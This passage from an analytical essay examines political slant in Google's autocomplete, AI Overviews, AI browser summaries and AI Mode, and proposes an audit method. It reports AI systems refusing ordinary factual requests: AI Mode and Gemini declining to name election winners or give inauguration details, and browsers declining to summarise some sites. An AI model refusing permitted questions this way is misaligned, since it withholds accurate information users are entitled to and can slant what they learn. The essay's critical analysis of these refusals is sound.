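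Collecting the data for an American version would be feasible. *Computational Methods in Professional Communication* (2020) describes a project that saved suggestions from three search engines for more than 2,000 German politicians twice a day for two years, controlling for location. The legality of collecting the data is less certain. Google sued over the automated copying of its results, and Techdirt reports that a judge dismissed the case in July 2026 but allowed Google to refile.

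### Inquiries and later complaints

Congress could demand the internal records that auditors lack, and several Republicans tried to obtain them. The House Judiciary Committee questioned Google first. The lawyer for Google's parent company, Alphabet, gave the committee the same explanation that Marshall received, according to National Review's *Google Admits to Omitting Trump Assassination Attempt from Search Autocomplete Feature* (2024). The committee's chairman, Jim Jordan, called the "president donald" bug a "vague excuse" and asked how Americans could be confident that the problem would not recur, according to The Daily Wire's *Google Says ‘Bug’ Kept Donald Trump Out of Auto-Generated Search Suggestions* (2024).

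On 14 August the House Oversight Committee opened its own investigation and requested documents on how autocomplete was designed. Its chairman, James Comer, said he wanted to know whether such failures came from a technical error, a safety policy or "a specific intent to mislead" (House Oversight Committee, 2024). In September Marshall (2024) asked a Senate committee to call Pichai to testify, arguing that Google "got caught playing politics".

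Later complaints have mostly been about other parts of Google. In October 2024 the House Judiciary Committee (2024) wrote to Alphabet about search results for Trump's interview with the podcaster Joe Rogan. Two years later, Cornelio (2026) made a similar complaint about news headlines in *45 of 87 Trump Headlines on Google News Were Negative, 1 Positive*, and Molloy described Google's chatbot refusing to answer a question about the 2020 election.

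### What users want from moderation

Research suggests that users object less to moderation than to hidden removals. Urman, Hannak and Makhortykh (2023), in *User Attitudes to Content Moderation in Web Search*, surveyed 398 American adults about search results, though not about suggestions. Of these, 84% supported warnings for misleading results and 85% supported them for offensive ones. Only 58% wanted search engines to remove misleading results, and for offensive results 43% supported removal and 41% opposed it. Conservatives were less supportive of every measure except the removal of offensive results, where politics made no significant difference.

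Jhaver interviewed 20 regular users about autocomplete for *Users' Perspectives on Content Moderation of Web Search Autocomplete Suggestions*. They broadly agreed that search engines should remove plainly inappropriate suggestions, such as those that lead to illegal content, but found it hard to say where the line should be. They wanted to see the sources behind suggestions, report bad ones more easily, learn what happened to their reports, and set their own filters. The sample is too small to show how common these views are.

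Google could meet part of this demand by telling users when a filter has removed suggestions. Microsoft has said that it adds a note at the bottom of Bing's results page when it has removed a result. A similar note under Google's search box in July 2024 would have let users immediately rule out a lack of searches as the reason suggestions were missing, though they would still have had to trust Google about the reason for the filter.

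## AI-written answers on the results page

For some searches, Google now shows an AI Overview above the links. A language model writes this answer from several web pages. An auditor can compare an extracted snippet with its source page, but an AI Overview is in Google's own words and typically cites about eight pages, so no single page can serve as the baseline. Many queries get no AI Overview, and Google doesn't publish its criteria for showing one.

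Slanted wording could matter more in an AI-written answer than in a snippet, because fewer people read past the answer. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, cite a randomised experiment in which these answers reduced clicks on ordinary links by 38%. They also cite an experiment with mock search pages in which AI summaries shifted people's support for policies.

### Which searches get an answer

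Xu and colleagues took 55,393 queries from Google's public list of trending US searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026. They ran each one from Virginia in a browser with no search history. Google showed an AI Overview for 13.7% of the queries. It showed one for 64.7% of those that began with a question word, such as "how" or "did", and for 9.5% of the rest.

Google showed AI-written answers for only 7.5% of searches about politics and 9.6% of those about law and government, compared with 26.6% of those about health. Google says it holds back answers on sensitive or fast-changing topics, but health is also sensitive. Xu and colleagues see "hidden editorial choices" in this variation.

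That may be right, but the figures don't separate a query's topic from its form. Across all topics, two-word queries got an answer only 3.4% of the time, and many trending political searches are probably just a politician's name. Sports searches, at 9.8%, were also below average. To show that Google limits AI answers on politics in particular, researchers would need to compare political and non-political questions of similar length and form.

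The study also doesn't show whether Google answers questions about one party more often than the other, and it may be too small to tell. Even if all 2,166 political queries had named a party, split evenly between the two, a gap of less than about two percentage points could easily have been due to chance.

### The sites behind the answers

Xu and colleagues scored websites for credibility on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines several sets of ratings. Reuters scores 1.00, the New York Times 0.86 and Facebook 0.41. The sites cited in AI Overviews averaged 0.732, compared with 0.611 for all the links on the first page of results.

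AI Overviews cited more credible sites than the first page as a whole. Social media and video sites probably explain much of the difference, since they supplied half of the first-page links but only 14% of the citations. The first link was slightly more credible than the cited sites, averaging 0.777 compared with 0.740 in searches where both had scores.

On average, 29.8% of the sites cited in an AI-written answer did not appear on the first page of results for the same search, so an audit of the links can't establish which outlets supplied the answer. The citations could lean further left or right than the links below them, but Xu and colleagues did not measure political leaning.

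*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) measured the political slant of the news outlets that AI search models cite, though it did not cover AI Overviews. The data came from a website where people put questions to two AI search models and chose the better answer. Between March and May 2025, answers from Google, OpenAI and Perplexity models contained 366,087 citations, 9% of them to news outlets. Yang scored each outlet from −1 to 1 by whether registered Democrats or Republicans shared its links on Twitter, and counted scores between −0.33 and 0.33 as centrist.

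| Models from | Left-leaning | Centrist | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 26.3% | 72.8% | 0.8% |
| Perplexity | 23.6% | 75.2% | 1.2% |
| OpenAI | 14.5% | 85.2% | 0.3% |

The paper gives the centrist figures for Google and Perplexity the other way round, but neither row would then add up to 100%.

Yang concludes that all three companies' models have a pronounced left-leaning bias. Right-leaning outlets were rare, but the size of the lean depends heavily on the scoring. Yang's scoring treats The New York Times and CNN as centrist, while Media Bias/Fact Check places both on the left, so its ratings would probably show a larger lean. On the other hand, four of the 20 outlets that Google's models cited most count as left-leaning, and three of those are foreign: Al Jazeera, the Chinese portal Sina and India's The Hindu. They count as left-leaning because American Democrats share their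 links more than Republicans do, which is weak evidence that a foreign outlet is liberal.

Yang also had no count of the news available to the models, and few of the questions were political. One study that Yang cites compared Google News with an AI search tool built on an OpenAI model, sending more than 80,000 queries to both. The tool's results were slightly less left-leaning than Google News's. This suggests that much of an AI answer's lean may come from ordinary news search, although the tool was not a Google product.

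Users may not penalise an answer for citing news outlets with a political lean. In 1,534 of Yang's comparisons where both answers cited news and the user picked a winner, the outlets' lean made no significant difference to which answer the user chose.

### Do rewritten summaries remove the slant?

Hu and colleagues found that extracted snippets were often more one-sided than the pages they came from, and raised the possibility of Google writing its own summaries. The closest test so far involves web browsers that summarise an article when the reader asks. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) used Google's Chrome, Microsoft's Edge and Perplexity's Comet to summarise 13,777 political articles from 15 American outlets.

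The language model GPT-5.2 labelled each article and summary from −2 (far left) to 2 (far right). On average across the browsers, 28.3% of left-leaning articles and 33.3% of right-leaning ones got a less biased summary, and 94.7% of neutral articles got a neutral one. The table shows the overall effect, calculated from the published counts.

| | Left-leaning | Neutral | Right-leaning | Average score |
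|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original articles | 21.2% | 60.8% | 18.0% | −0.02 |
| Chrome summaries | 16.7% | 67.9% | 15.5% | −0.01 |
| Comet summaries | 19.4% | 62.7% | 17.9% | 0.00 |
| Edge summaries | 15.8% | 74.8% | 9.4% | −0.06 |

Comet reduced slant overall by much less than the reduction rates suggest. It toned down about a fifth of the slanted articles, more than 1,000, but the number of slanted texts fell by only 261. Several hundred neutral articles must therefore have received slanted summaries. Comet added bias to only a small share of neutral articles, but there were so many of them that this cancelled most of the reduction.

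Google Chrome's summaries made the news more neutral but barely changed its average slant (by about 0.01). Edge's summaries moved the average slightly left because they toned down 53% of right-leaning articles but only 34% of left-leaning ones. Xia and colleagues also measured attitudes to the parties and found that all three browsers softened praise of Republicans more often than criticism of them (41.2% against 22.6% on average).

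After reading 20 of the articles, the researchers suggested that summaries can lose praise more easily than criticism, because praise is often in an article's framing while criticism tends to be its substance. This is plausible but may not explain all of Edge's behaviour, since Edge introduced its summary as "neutral" for 6.6% of pro-Republican articles and only 1.9% of pro-Democratic ones.

The labels may also overstate how much partisan language disappeared. The researchers told GPT-5.2 to ignore views that a writer only quotes or describes. Suppose an article says that "burdensome regulation" is destroying jobs, and the summary says, "The author argues that burdensome regulation is destroying jobs." GPT-5.2 could correctly label the article right-leaning and the summary neutral, but a dictionary would find the same Republican phrase in both. People checked the ideology labels on only 25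 articles and their 75 summaries, and one annotator agreed with the model 80% of the time.

There is good evidence that AI summaries often present news in a more neutral voice, but not that they remove partisan cues. The browsers also summarized one article at a time, with no search query to influence what they selected. AI Overviews combine several pages, and no published study appears to have compared their partisan wording with that of the source pages.

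The sample also had a political gap. Xia and colleagues considered including Breitbart and ZeroHedge but dropped both because the browsers consistently declined to summarise their pages. The study therefore can't show how the browsers would treat those sites' articles, and a reader who relied on the summaries would get nothing from either site.

### The 2020 election in AI Mode

A refusal to answer can be slanted even if its wording is neutral. On 27 October 2026, a week before the midterm elections, a user of the social network Bluesky posted a screenshot of AI Mode, the chatbot built into Google Search, declining to say who won the 2020 presidential election. Katz (2026) reports in *Google's AI Mode Won't Say Who Won 2020 Election, but Gemini Will* that AI Mode, when tested the next day, directed users to the National Archives and the Federal Election Commission. Google's Gemini app named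 Joe Biden and gave the correct vote totals.

*Google responds to its AI refusing to say who won 2020 election* (Bickerton, 2026) reports that AI Mode named Donald Trump as the winner of the 2016 and 2024 elections but would not name a winner for 2020. According to Molloy, it also would not say whether Trump had won in 2020. The answer about 2020 depended on the user's location. A Fast Company journalist in Britain got Biden's name until she routed her connection through the United States.

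Google said its systems check answers about recent elections against news articles or Associated Press data, and answers about older elections against historical records. It blamed a "technical gap" that affected answers about 2020 and the 2022 Senate races. By the evening of 28 October, AI Mode was naming Biden again.

Google gave this explanation partly in reply to Zeke Hausfather, a writer in San Francisco, who had accused the company of having "specifically prevented" its AI from naming the winner. Molloy noted that Google had given $1 million to Trump's inauguration and that YouTube had paid him $24.5 million to settle a lawsuit, but warned against jumping to conclusions. Molloy guessed that the checking system had failed and that AI Mode sent people elsewhere because it couldn't verify an answer.

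An earlier post by the same Bluesky user supports Google's account. Minutes before posting the 2020 screenshot, the user had posted a refusal to say whether Lisa Murkowski, a Republican senator, was up for re-election. Murkowski last ran in 2022, and Google had not yet mentioned that year's Senate races. Both 2020 and 2022 could have fallen between the "recent" data and the "historical" records. But Google did not explain why the question got an answer from Canada and Taiwan. It may run the check only for users in the United States, though it hasn't said so.

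The explanation could have been tested on the 2022 Senate races. Both parties won seats, so a fault unrelated to party should have blocked the names of both Republican and Democratic winners. Nobody seems to have run that test before Google fixed the problem.

A phrase dictionary would have missed this episode because advice to consult the Federal Election Commission contains no partisan cues, so the answer gets no score and drops out of the average. Yet naming the winner in 2016 and 2024 but not in 2020 treats a settled result as doubtful, which favours Trump's false claim that he won. Auditors can measure this kind of slant by asking matched questions about each party and counting how many get a direct answer.

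Refusing every election question still draws complaints. In 2024, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot declined to give any election results, and Google said Gemini's refusal applied worldwide, according to The Decoder's *Google and Microsoft rightly lack confidence in their AI chatbots*. In January 2025, Gemini wouldn't give the time, day or place of Trump's inauguration, responding that it couldn't help with "elections and political figures". The Media Research Center's site called this defiance of Trump in *Google AI Undermines Trump’s Inauguration in Latest Act of Defiance* (2025). A rule that covers every politician is most noticeable for whoever is in the news, as with filters on autocomplete.

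### Scoring an answer against the pages it cites

When Google does provide an AI-written answer, auditors could score its wording by adapting the method used for snippets. Xu and colleagues have already done much of the preparatory work. They split the answers into 98,020 separate claims and used a language model to compare each with the full text of the cited pages, excluding social media. The pages did not support 11.0% of the claims, most of which were missing from the pages rather than contradicted by them. For political searches, about 6% of claims were unsupported.

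A dictionary audit could work like this:

1. Save the answer, the pages it cites and the first page of links at the same time, since web pages change.
2. Remove the query's words from all the text.
3. Calculate the text score, Γ, for the answer, the cited pages and the pages behind the links.
4. Take random passages from the cited pages, as long as the answer in total, and score them for comparison.

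The shift from the links to the answer then has two parts:

Γ(answer) − Γ(links) = [Γ(answer) − Γ(cited pages)] + [Γ(cited pages) − Γ(links)]

The first bracket measures the effect of Google's wording, and the second measures the effect of its choice of sources. If the links score −0.10, the cited pages −0.25 and the answer −0.20, the choice of sources moved the score 0.15 to the left and the wording moved it 0.05 back to the right.

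Auditors would have to decide how much weight to give each cited page. Suppose one page uses "climate crisis" (−0.91) six times, another uses "burdensome regulation" (0.81) twice, and the answer uses each phrase once. The answer scores −0.05. If the two pages count equally, they also average −0.05, so the answer's wording added no slant. If every phrase counts equally, the pages average −0.48, which puts the answer well to the right of them. Counting pages equally seems fairer when they are cited to represent different views, but an audit should report both results.

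It should also count the cues, because the average can't show whether rewriting removed them. If the cited pages have 8 cues in 3,000 words, a 150-word answer would have 0.4 at the same rate, so finding none in a single answer means little. Xu and colleagues collected 442 answers about politics, law and government, which would contain about 177 cues at that rate. Finding only 60 would be strong evidence that Google's model tones down partisan language.

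The hardest problem is that some neutral terms have partisan scores. "Estate tax" is the name in US law, but it scores −0.62 on the 2005 counts from Congress. If Google's model replaced "death tax" with "estate tax", the dictionary would record a large shift to the left. Auditors could list such official terms in advance and calculate the results both with their usual scores and with those scores set to zero.
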